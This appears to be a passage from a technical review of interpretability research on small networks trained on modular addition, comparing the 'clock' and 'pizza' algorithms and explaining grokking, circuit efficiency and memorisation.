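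The researchers then tested networks wider than those they had mapped. If the border keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with fully learned attention (an attention rate of 1). They trained transformers with a width of 1,024 at that rate and, "after several tries", obtained one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by both measures. They do not say what the other tries produced, so this shows that such networks exist, but not that they are typical.

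That network is also a reason to keep the names of algorithms and designs separate. McCracken and colleagues call any transformer with an attention rate of 0 a "pizza" and any with a rate of 1 a "clock". In that usage, the network with a width of 1,024 is a clock, although by the 2023 measures it ran the pizza algorithm.

Networks with no attention provide further support. The simplest of these add the two embeddings and pass the sum through one ReLU layer. Networks with a second ReLU layer were more pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and more nearly circular embeddings. The researchers suggest that the extra linear layer was responsible. When they removed the second ReLU from one such network, the one in which they traced a circle through 44 neurons, accuracy stayed at 100% and the error measured on the network's probabilities fell slightly, so the added layer in that network needed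 only its linear part.

These results fit the explanation but do not isolate the cause. Changing the width of the transformers changes several things at once. When the width goes from 32 to 512, each of the four heads goes from working with 8 numbers to working with 128, and the number of ReLU neurons rises from 128 to 2,048. No experiment varied the number of heads, or the number of neurons alone, which would be the natural way to test whether the balance between attention and the linear layers is the cause.

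### What a network can compute does not settle what it learns

Two of the designs without attention show this especially clearly. One places the embeddings of the two numbers side by side. The other adds them, but uses separate embeddings for the first and second numbers, so the embedding of 8 in first place can be unrelated to its embedding in second place.

The two designs can compute exactly the same functions, because in both, the input to each ReLU neuron is a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b, and training can set all of these numbers freely. But the networks that placed embeddings side by side had high distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular, while those with separate embeddings behaved much like the simplest design, which adds two embeddings from a shared list. Zhong and colleagues attribute such differences to inductive bias, the tendency of a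 design and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that are equally available.

The algorithm can also change during training. The researchers examined the logits of a transformer with an attention rate of 1 at several points in training. Early on, the logits had a pattern like the pizza's, which gradually disappeared. The researchers report this for a single network. If it is common, when training stops may also affect which algorithm the network uses, although a network stopped early might not yet have perfect accuracy.

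Other changes made little difference. The researchers replaced the ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function of a similar shape. They gave the two tokens of a transformer separate embeddings, and they added an equals sign to the input as a third token. In each case they still found both algorithms and a transition between them. All of their experiments used the same p and the same share of pairs for training, so the results don't show whether the border would move with a larger p or less data.

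### Hybrids

Some networks near the border had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. This is possible because a network adds up the logits from its circles, and each circle can compute its contribution by either method.

Their evidence for hybrids is indirect, however. They infer that hybrids exist because the transition is continuous, although they call it sharp in their introduction. Both measures describe the network as a whole, so a score halfway between clock and pizza could come from two clock circles and two pizza circles, or from four circles that all do something in between. Circle isolation could distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report using it on a hybrid. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless describe the paper as having shown that both circuits can coexist in one network,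 although its own heading on the subject begins with "Possibly".

### Networks without circles

The main plots leave out most of the trained networks because they include only those with circular embeddings. These made up 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The finding that clocks and pizzas dominate therefore applies to about a third of the one-layer networks and a small minority of the deeper ones. Adding the excluded one-layer networks back into the plots made the pattern noisier.

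A network's circularity measures how well single-frequency waves fit the first four principal components of its embedding. It is the average, over the four components, of the share of each component's variation that its best-fitting wave explains. A network counted as circular if this average reached 99.5%. Models A and B both had about 99.8%.

The test is strict. Even if three components are perfect waves, the fourth must be at least 98% a single wave for the network to pass, so the excluded group may include nearly circular networks as well as quite different ones. In one example, the first component put the numbers along a line. In another, the first three components traced a looping curve in three dimensions, which the researchers compare to a Lissajous curve, the figure made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other.

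That comparison suggests one way an ordinary network could fail the test. If two circles in an embedding are about the same size, principal component analysis may return components that each mix waves from both circles and so contain two frequencies. The network would then count as non-circular even though its numbers lay on two perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues did not check how often this happened. They found that some of the excluded networks had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity typical of the pizza algorithm, but left detailed analysis of the whole group to later work.

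## Are the clock and the pizza really different algorithms?

McCracken and colleagues measured the frequencies in the principal components of embeddings that did not appear to form circles, and found that the odd shapes appear when two components belong to circles of different frequencies. In one network with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, two components with the same frequency traced a circle, while two with different frequencies traced a Lissajous curve. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues left out of their plots may therefore have used ordinary circles.

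This supports the paper's larger claim that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use one algorithm when described abstractly enough. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members, went further and concluded that the clock does not occur in practice.

### Neurons that add two waves

Both papers start from what a single ReLU neuron receives. They propose that nearly every neuron in the first ReLU layer is "simple", meaning that its input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency:

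input = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The angles φ₁ and φ₂ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. The formula contains no products such as cos wa · cos wb, which do appear in the formulas Nanda and colleagues had used to describe the neurons. If the neurons are simple, attention has not yet done the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs.

McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's input with the best-fitting waves and checking whether the network still answered every sum correctly. They used networks with one to four ReLU layers and trained ten seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. In networks without attention, the replacement worked in every layer across much of the range of settings. In transformers, simple waves were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. The fit improved with the number of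 neurons. In a layer of 512, some neurons had traces of a second frequency, which faded as the layer grew towards 16,000.

For networks with one ReLU layer and no attention, He and colleagues explain why each neuron settles on a single frequency. They prove that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases line up. The proof does not cover transformers, which are the networks in dispute.

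### Sorting numbers into groups

McCracken and colleagues explain how these neurons work together by comparing them with the Chinese remainder theorem. With p = 12, a circle of frequency 4 moves 120° per step, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land on the same point. A neuron that uses only this circle cannot distinguish these numbers from each other, but it can distinguish them from 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each of these groups is called a coset. This circle sorts numbers by their remainder after division by 3, and a circle of frequency 3 sorts them by remainder after division by 4.

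According to the theorem, these two remainders together identify any number from 0 to 11. For 8 + 6, the remainders after division by 3 are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders after division by 4 are 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists.

The method works for 12 because 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor. It does not work for 59, which is prime, because every circle puts all 59 numbers at different points. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on a circle. Which numbers are neighbours depends on the frequency. With p = 13 and frequency 1, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. With frequency 5, a step of 8 moves a number by 40/13 turns, which is three full turns plus 1/13 of a turn, so the neighbours of 2 are 10 and 7.

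Suppose the answer is 2. The numbers within two places of it are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first circle, and 12, 7, 2, 10 and 5 on the second. Neither group identifies the answer on its own, but 2 is the only number in both. A network adds up the logits from its circles rather than comparing lists, and the answer near the centre of every group gets the highest total.

McCracken and colleagues call this procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They first expected networks to use the exact theorem when p has suitable factors. At p = 66, networks of every design tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets, but they mixed them with other frequencies, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons that used each kind.

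### Why a few frequencies are enough

A wrong answer gets a high total only if it lies close to the correct answer on most of the circles. If the frequencies are random, a given wrong answer has about a 50% chance of lying within a quarter turn of the correct one on each circle. The chance that it is this close on all m circles is about 1 in 2^m. There are p − 1 wrong answers, so roughly log₂ p circles are enough to make it unlikely that any of them is this close on every circle. For p = 59 this is about six circles, and doubling p adds one more.

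McCracken and colleagues derive a more precise condition. With m random frequencies, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, so at least five frequencies are needed at p = 59 and nine at p = 4,013. They trained transformers with constant and learned attention at values of p up to 4,013, and in both designs the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to ln p. They also made the transformers wider as p grew, so p was not the only thing that changed.

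The derivation is partly heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which fits badly far from the peak. It also assumes every circle contributes equally for every pair of inputs. This is true of the clock's logits but not the pizza's, which shrink when the inputs are nearly opposite. The formula therefore omits the property that Zhong and colleagues used to define the pizza.

A network with one ReLU layer, no attention and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, which is 29 at p = 59. Adding either a second layer or a learned embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

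### A disc or a doughnut

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. What these neurons receive as a group depends on their phases. If each neuron's two phases are equal, so that φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, its input can be rewritten as:

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The numbers a and b now appear only in the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. So the neurons together receive only the midpoint, however many there are. The midpoints for all pairs of inputs fill a disc.

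If the two phases are independent, the neurons together receive all four coordinates: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Each pair (a, b) has its own point, so opposite numbers cause no difficulty.

The clock algorithm would produce a circle rather than either of these shapes, because it sends all pairs with the same sum to the same point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a circle cannot arise from simple neurons whose two phases follow the same distribution. The proof adds little by itself, since the clock requires products and simple neurons contain none. Whether real networks use the clock therefore depends on what trained neurons receive.

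The most direct evidence comes from the two networks that started the debate, whose weights Zhong and colleagues had published: Model A, their example of a pizza, and Model B, their example of a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of neurons in each, the frequency-17 group in Model A and the frequency-21 group in Model B. In both groups, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. A network that placed the two embeddings side by side needed four components, each explaining about 25%, as expected for a torus.

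In Model B's group, the neurons' total output was also highest when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on a − b as a sign of the pizza algorithm, but they measured it in the final logits, where Model B showed little of it. Both measurements can be right, because a second signal may even out Model B's logits, as in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied.

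### Hundreds of trained networks

Two checkpoints might be unusual, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained many networks at p = 59. The appendix reports 703 networks for each of four designs, but the main text reports 703 in total. The paper also gives two different sizes for the ReLU layer, 512 and 1,024 neurons.

For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs (a, b) that activated it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, this pair has a = b. They then compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to distinguish. The table gives the values from the paper's appendix, including comparisons of the two measures Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023.

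| Designs compared | Inputs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and no attention, embeddings added | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Learned attention and no attention, embeddings added | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Constant attention and no attention, embeddings side by side | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
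| Learned attention and no attention, embeddings side by side | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

On all three measures, the two transformers are closer to each other than to either design without attention. The table's value of 0.03 is small, and a caption in the main text gives it as 0.02.

The researchers also compared the shapes by counting holes. A disc is one piece with no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. These counts, called Betti numbers, would separate a clock from a pizza in the first layer, because a circle has a loop and a disc doesn't. The researchers trained 100 seeds of each design with one, two and three ReLU layers. Both kinds of transformer mostly produced discs in the first layer, as did networks that added the embeddings without attention. Networks that placed the embeddings side by side produced a torus. From the second layer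 on, the transformers had discs or circles, with somewhat fewer discs when attention was learned. The method tends to miss small holes, and when the researchers checked some apparent discs in the logits by hand, each turned out to be a ring with a small hole.

### Where the two transformers still differ

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. For the inputs that activate neurons most, significance means little because the comparison used 20,000 samples from each design, enough to detect a trivial difference. The value of 0.78 for gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. The appendix labels it a "very strong difference", yet the accompanying text describes the two transformers as "very close to each other under all metrics". That text also says both are far from adding the embeddings, but a heading in the main text describes all three designs as nearly the same.

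Model B's low gradient symmetricity had already ruled out a computation that uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its attention must contribute something that the disc does not show. The disc shows where the 3,481 pairs end up, but the gradients also depend on how the network would respond to slight changes in its learned embeddings. Two networks could produce the same disc and still respond differently to those changes.

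In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention, a few neurons in the first ReLU layer receive a wave in a + b as well as the two simple waves. They conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linear layer, too weak to give every neuron such a wave. The clock's multiplication also produces a wave in a + b, so these networks seem to do a little of the clock's computation before the ReLU layer and most of it later.

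The experiments also leave the 2023 transition unexplained. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared only attention rates of 0 and 1, and they did not repeat Zhong and colleagues' experiments with different widths. They suggest that the 2023 measures mainly reflect how far a neuron's two phases differ. If so, networks on either side of the transition would differ in degree, with the phase difference growing gradually as the attention rate rises. Measuring the phases at intermediate rates and several widths would test this.

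The networks with learned attention also had a learning rate three times as high and a weight decay 25 times as strong as the networks at the other end. This makes the similarity between the designs more impressive, but the remaining differences are harder to attribute to attention.

### An earlier dispute about permutations

Researchers had already disagreed about the algorithm in another small network, and how they resolved it is a useful comparison. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into the single permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, which makes 14,400 pairs. Unlike addition, combining permutations depends on their order, so it can't be reduced to several modular additions done side by side. Operations of this general kind can be reduced that way when order doesn't matter, and *Neural Networks Provably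 Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses this to extend the analysis by He and colleagues.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that networks with one ReLU layer solve the task by turning each permutation into a matrix and multiplying the matrices, which generalises the clock's addition of angles. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which sorted the permutations into cosets.

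One of their examples is, in effect, a neuron that helps determine whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves this object to some middle place, and the second moves whichever object is in a particular middle place to place 1. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible middle places, then subtracts the number for the first rearrangement's middle place from the number for the second's. The result is zero only if the two middle places are the same, in which case the object reaches place 1. The ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron does the subtraction in reverse. The answers for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the combined rearrangement.

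In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts left out part of the structure. The network contains the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, but they only rearrange a small set of learned vectors. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Grouping the permutations by which vector they move to which place gives the cosets that Stander and colleagues saw.

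Wu and colleagues then turned their explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. The program ran three times faster than checking every pair of inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, the guaranteed accuracy was below 95%, so the new explanation may still be incomplete for those networks.

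McCracken and colleagues cite the cosets that Stander and colleagues found as evidence that one algorithm covers both permutations and modular addition, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They did not train any networks on permutations, and they conjecture that the algorithm extends to other operations. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that cosets alone do not fully explain even the permutation case.

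### How much detail belongs in an algorithm?

Wu and colleagues reconciled two accounts by adding detail, and the combined account supported proofs that neither had supported before. McCracken and colleagues instead reconcile the clock and the pizza by leaving detail out. They call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem a template and compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a map by visiting all the nearest points, then the points one step further out, and so on. Programmers can store the list of points in different ways and still be using breadth-first search. They argue that very different clock and pizza circuits can likewise carry out the same template.

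But a program can store its list differently and still visit the points in the same order, whereas the choice between clock and pizza affects the logits and, when only one circle is left, which sums the network gets wrong. The template covers both algorithms, so nobody could predict these differences from it.

The template excludes a network that has stored all 3,481 answers without using waves, and it predicts how the number of frequencies grows with p, which nobody could work out from the addition table alone. But its central theorem, that neurons respond only to approximate cosets, is very easy to satisfy. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbours on a circle, and any wave of the right frequency is positive on such a run. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-like neuron satisfies the theorem, and say this is why they devote most of the paper to showing that neurons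 are wave-like.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose an even broader description, in which all the designs they studied, including the one with embeddings side by side, carry out the same map from a torus to a circle. The map takes the angles wa and wb to their sum, w(a+b), which is modular addition expressed geometrically. Any network that places its inputs on circles and answers correctly must therefore carry out this map in some form, whatever steps it uses. In Marr's terms, the map belongs to the top level, which describes what a system computes rather than how. McCracken and colleagues place their own template at that level in an appendix, although they call it an algorithm throughout the paper.

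If an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, adding two angles and doubling the angle of a midpoint are different algorithms, because they use different intermediate results. The evidence from 2025 weakens this distinction much less than it weakens the claim that trained transformers divide neatly between the two. Model B, the original example of a clock, appears to pass something close to a midpoint to its ReLU layer and to produce logits without the pizza's stripes. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues find a similar pattern in both kinds of transformer, with pizza-like neurons in the first ReLU layer and clock-like waves in later layers and the logits. This account fits the measurements better than the claim that the clock never occurs in practice.

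Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, but not all other researchers have adopted its conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, cites the clock and pizza as evidence of multiple solutions. It also cites McCracken and colleagues' unified account, without choosing between the two views.

### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

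In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also treat the pizza as a separate algorithm, but they mainly ask how much networks can differ when the algorithm stays the same. They trained networks with two layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs for testing. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger adjustments than others, and weight decay shrinks the neurons that receive small ones. They compared this with a procedure that rescales the learning signal to the same size for every neuron in the first layer.

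They measured the size of the circuit from the weights that lead out of each neuron in that layer. If a few neurons have large outgoing weights and the rest have almost none, the "effective" number of neurons is small. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and the modified procedure gave about 254. Average test accuracy also differed, at 99.8% for ordinary training and 97.6% for the modified procedure. But in a separate experiment with layers of 2,048 neurons, both procedures gave 99.8% accuracy and the circuits still differed greatly in size.

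Several checks support the claim that both used the same algorithm. Both relied on a limited set of frequencies. When the researchers fitted the clock's formula to each network's logits on the training pairs, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every test pair. Adding the pizza's formula to the fit made almost no difference. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.97, but this is weak evidence against the pizza because these networks place their two inputs side by side, and networks with that design also had high distance irrelevance in the 2023 experiments. The clock's formula also explained only 57% of the variation in the logits after ordinary training and 42% after the modified procedure. The networks may therefore share the part of the computation that determines the answer but differ in much of the rest.

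How well a network withstood losing neurons depended on the size of its circuit and on which neurons were deleted first. When the researchers repeatedly deleted the neuron whose loss lowered accuracy most, test accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the networks with smaller circuits and after 61 in those with larger ones. When they instead started with the neurons that had the smallest outgoing weights, the networks with smaller circuits held up better. Many of their neurons did almost nothing, so they kept at least 90% accuracy until 62% of all their neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the networks with larger circuits.

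Those idle neurons were useful for learning a new task. When the networks were then trained on subtraction, those with smaller circuits took an average of 640 passes through the data to reach 90% test accuracy. Those with larger circuits took 1,540, slightly more than the 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons before training on subtraction. Accuracy on addition did not change, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652.

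## How can a network that memorised look like one that learned the rule?

A clock network and a pizza network that both add perfectly give the same answer to every sum. A memorising solution stores the training answers, while a generalising solution computes the rule. These two solutions agree only on the training examples, so a test on unseen sums should distinguish them.

Such a test can tell the two solutions apart if a network contains only one of them. But a network can contain both, and the balance between them can shift for thousands of rounds of training while the training score stays at 100%.

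### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of delayed change in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as modular addition, modular division and combining permutations. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly every training example right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

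At step 10,000, the network had memorised its training examples and learned little else. The same design, trained for longer on the same data, learned the rule, so a poor test score at one moment is weak evidence of what further training would produce.

Less training data makes the delay longer. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

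### How the mechanism changes while training accuracy stays at 100%

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113 and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. The researchers looked inside the network during this delay.

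They began with the finished network, which used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and called these the key frequencies. To see how much the network relied on these frequencies at earlier stages, they measured its loss, which is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is close to 0 if the network is always right and confident, and ln 113, or about 4.73, if it gives all 113 answers the same probability.

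For any possible answer, the logits for all pairs form a grid of 113 rows and 113 columns. A Fourier transform rewrites such a grid exactly as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues changed this sum in two ways and recalculated the loss each time:

- For the restricted loss, they kept the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies and deleted everything else. This loss is low if the part of the logits that follows the rule can give the right answers by itself.
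- For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low if the network can answer those pairs without the rule. Stored answers follow no simple pattern, so they should be spread over many waves and lose little when a few disappear.

The two measures use only the waves in the logits, regardless of how the network produces them, so the dispute about the clock and pizza algorithms hardly affects this result.

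The measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network keeps giving the same correct answers to the training pairs, and neither training nor test performance reveals that how it produces them is changing. But the excluded loss rises, which shows that those answers depend increasingly on the key frequencies.

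Test performance stays poor in this phase because the network adds the logits from both solutions. Suppose the rule adds 4 to the correct answer's logit, and the stored part adds 10 to whatever answer it produces. Both add to the correct answer on a training pair, but on an unseen pair the stored part may add its 10 to a wrong answer, so the network answers wrongly even though it has the rule. During cleanup, the total size of the weights drops sharply, which suggests that weight decay is removing the stored part.

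Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, so the two measures are better at explaining a jump afterwards than at predicting one. They acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance when a jump will happen.

### Why training replaces a perfect fit

Even at 100% training accuracy, a network can lower its loss by making the correct logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights to be smaller. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that grokking results from the balance between these two pressures.

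A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The size of the weights is measured by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two circuits each give correct answers a logit of 10, but one has a norm of 20 and the other a norm of 30. The penalty from weight decay grows with the square of the norm, so the second circuit's penalty is 2.25 times as large for the same logits. If a network contains both, training can reduce the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

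On this account, grokking happens when a generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested the logic in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and trained only how strongly each table contributed. Test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. It never fell when the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally quick to learn. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

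Whether computing the rule takes smaller weights than memorising the examples depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs larger weights to keep its logits at the same size. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right, so it doesn't have to change.

To check this in real transformers, Varma and colleagues needed networks that used only one of the solutions. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves the rule uses. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size, while the generalising networks did not. Random answers may exaggerate the norm that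 memorising requires, since a network that memorises true sums can store a + b and b + a as one fact. The norm also varied a good deal between seeds.

The two solutions are equally efficient at a training set size that Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Memorising is more efficient below that size, and the rule is more efficient above it. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both in the same proportion, so it should not change the critical size.

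### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete addition table for p = 113 until they answered every sum correctly, then continued training them on only part of the same table. The networks kept the rule if that part was large enough, but below a certain size their accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. The change was sharp, and it came at the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The researchers found similar results on other tasks.

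Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two solutions and a middling test score. The theory does not predict whether this will happen, since training could also produce just one solution. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12 to 16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed what they call semi-grokking. In one example, test accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%.

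Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because it is rare and the theory merely allows it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely, and Varma and colleagues suspect that some of the six would have too. An accuracy of 83% can therefore come from a network that has the rule but also has a stored part strong enough to override it on some sums, rather than from one that has learned a rule covering only 83% of cases.

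The main gap in the theory is that it relies on weight decay, which the division run that made grokking famous did not use. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, so whether grokking needs it seems to depend on the set-up. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

### Separate groups of neurons

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the two solutions appear as different waves in the logits. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found them in different neurons of a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. The input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three from 1,000 examples.

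At several points in training, the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest set that still gave the same answers as the full network. Before the jump in test accuracy, this set included a large share of the neurons. Afterwards, it included only 6 neurons in three of the runs and 8 in the other two. Shortly before the jump, the weights of these few neurons began to grow quickly, while those of most other neurons shrank.

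Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, and a network can compute their product with one neuron for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also give a design that needs only six neurons. They suggest that their networks use versions of these designs, but their evidence is mainly the number of neurons. Four neurons can be enough for the task, though none of their networks did it with four.

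A small circuit is not a reliable sign of a generalising solution. Sager and colleagues' modified training procedure produced networks that added correctly using nearly all their neurons.

### Model size and chance

A network large enough to store its training set does not always begin by storing it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of each table. They estimated that these transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, the training answers, treated as random, amount to roughly 43,000 bits, so a network with about 55,000 weights should have room for them. Yet some networks well above the size needed for storage learned the rule with no delay. Only even larger ones consistently fitted the training set first and generalised later.

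Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning the rule. For each network size, they measured how many epochs it took to reach 99% test accuracy on division and how many it took to memorise a set of random answers of the same size. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising time fell more steeply. Memorising time depended mainly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the data filled. According to their fitted formula, raising that fraction from 10% to 30% makes memorising about nine times slower. Only small networks therefore learn the rule before they can memorise the data.

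The network size at which the two times are equal predicted fairly well where delays began. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means exactly the same order, but the delays began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The measured time to learn the rule also includes any memorising along the way, so it doesn't measure rule learning alone. The fitted formulas implied that above p ≈ 168 no network of any size would show a delay in all ten seeds. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

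For networks close to the boundary, tiny differences in arithmetic can decide the outcome. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if its accuracy on unseen sums reached 70%. Splitting calculations among several processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping everything else the same. The number of successes hardly changed, from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds switched between success and failure. One went from 80% accuracy to zero, and another from 25% to 100%. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds and again left the number of successes almost the same.

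Weight decay, by contrast, changed the success rate. Ootani found rates of 20% without it, 27% at a setting of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. In this set-up, a single run that fails to generalise is poor evidence about the task or the design, since the same run might have succeeded on another computer. Ootani's networks are very small, and nobody has shown that rounding matters this much in larger ones. The successful networks also did not place the digits on clean circles, so lacking a circular embedding would not show that a network had memorised.

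### A rule and stored answers in one network

When all the training answers are correct, it is hard to tell from the training pairs whether a network is using the rule or stored answers, because both give the same results. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving some training pairs wrong answers. A network that has stored the training set will repeat those errors, while one that computes the sum will give the correct answers.

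In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one layer of 500 neurons on half of the addition table for p = 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. A network trained without weight decay reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the unseen pairs, whose answers were correct. It had learned the rule and also stored about 1,600 exceptions to it.

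The researchers could tell the neurons apart by how regular their weights were. They used a measure called the inverse participation ratio. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the strengths of the different waves in a neuron's weights, the ratio is:

(A₁⁴ + A₂⁴ + …) / (A₁² + A₂² + …)²

The ratio is high when a single wave dominates and falls to 1/p when all waves are equally strong. In the network with both solutions, the neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons starting from the lowest ratio, the network stopped repeating the wrong answers but still did well on unseen pairs. When they started from the highest, the network did worse and worse on unseen pairs but still repeated the wrong answers. These deletions are good evidence that the two groups do different jobs, because each damaged one ability and largely spared the other.

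The balance depended on the training settings:

| Training conditions | Score on the corrupted training set | Score on unseen pairs | What the network contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | near 100% | near 100% | rule and stored errors |
| Strong weight decay | about 65% | near 100% | rule only |
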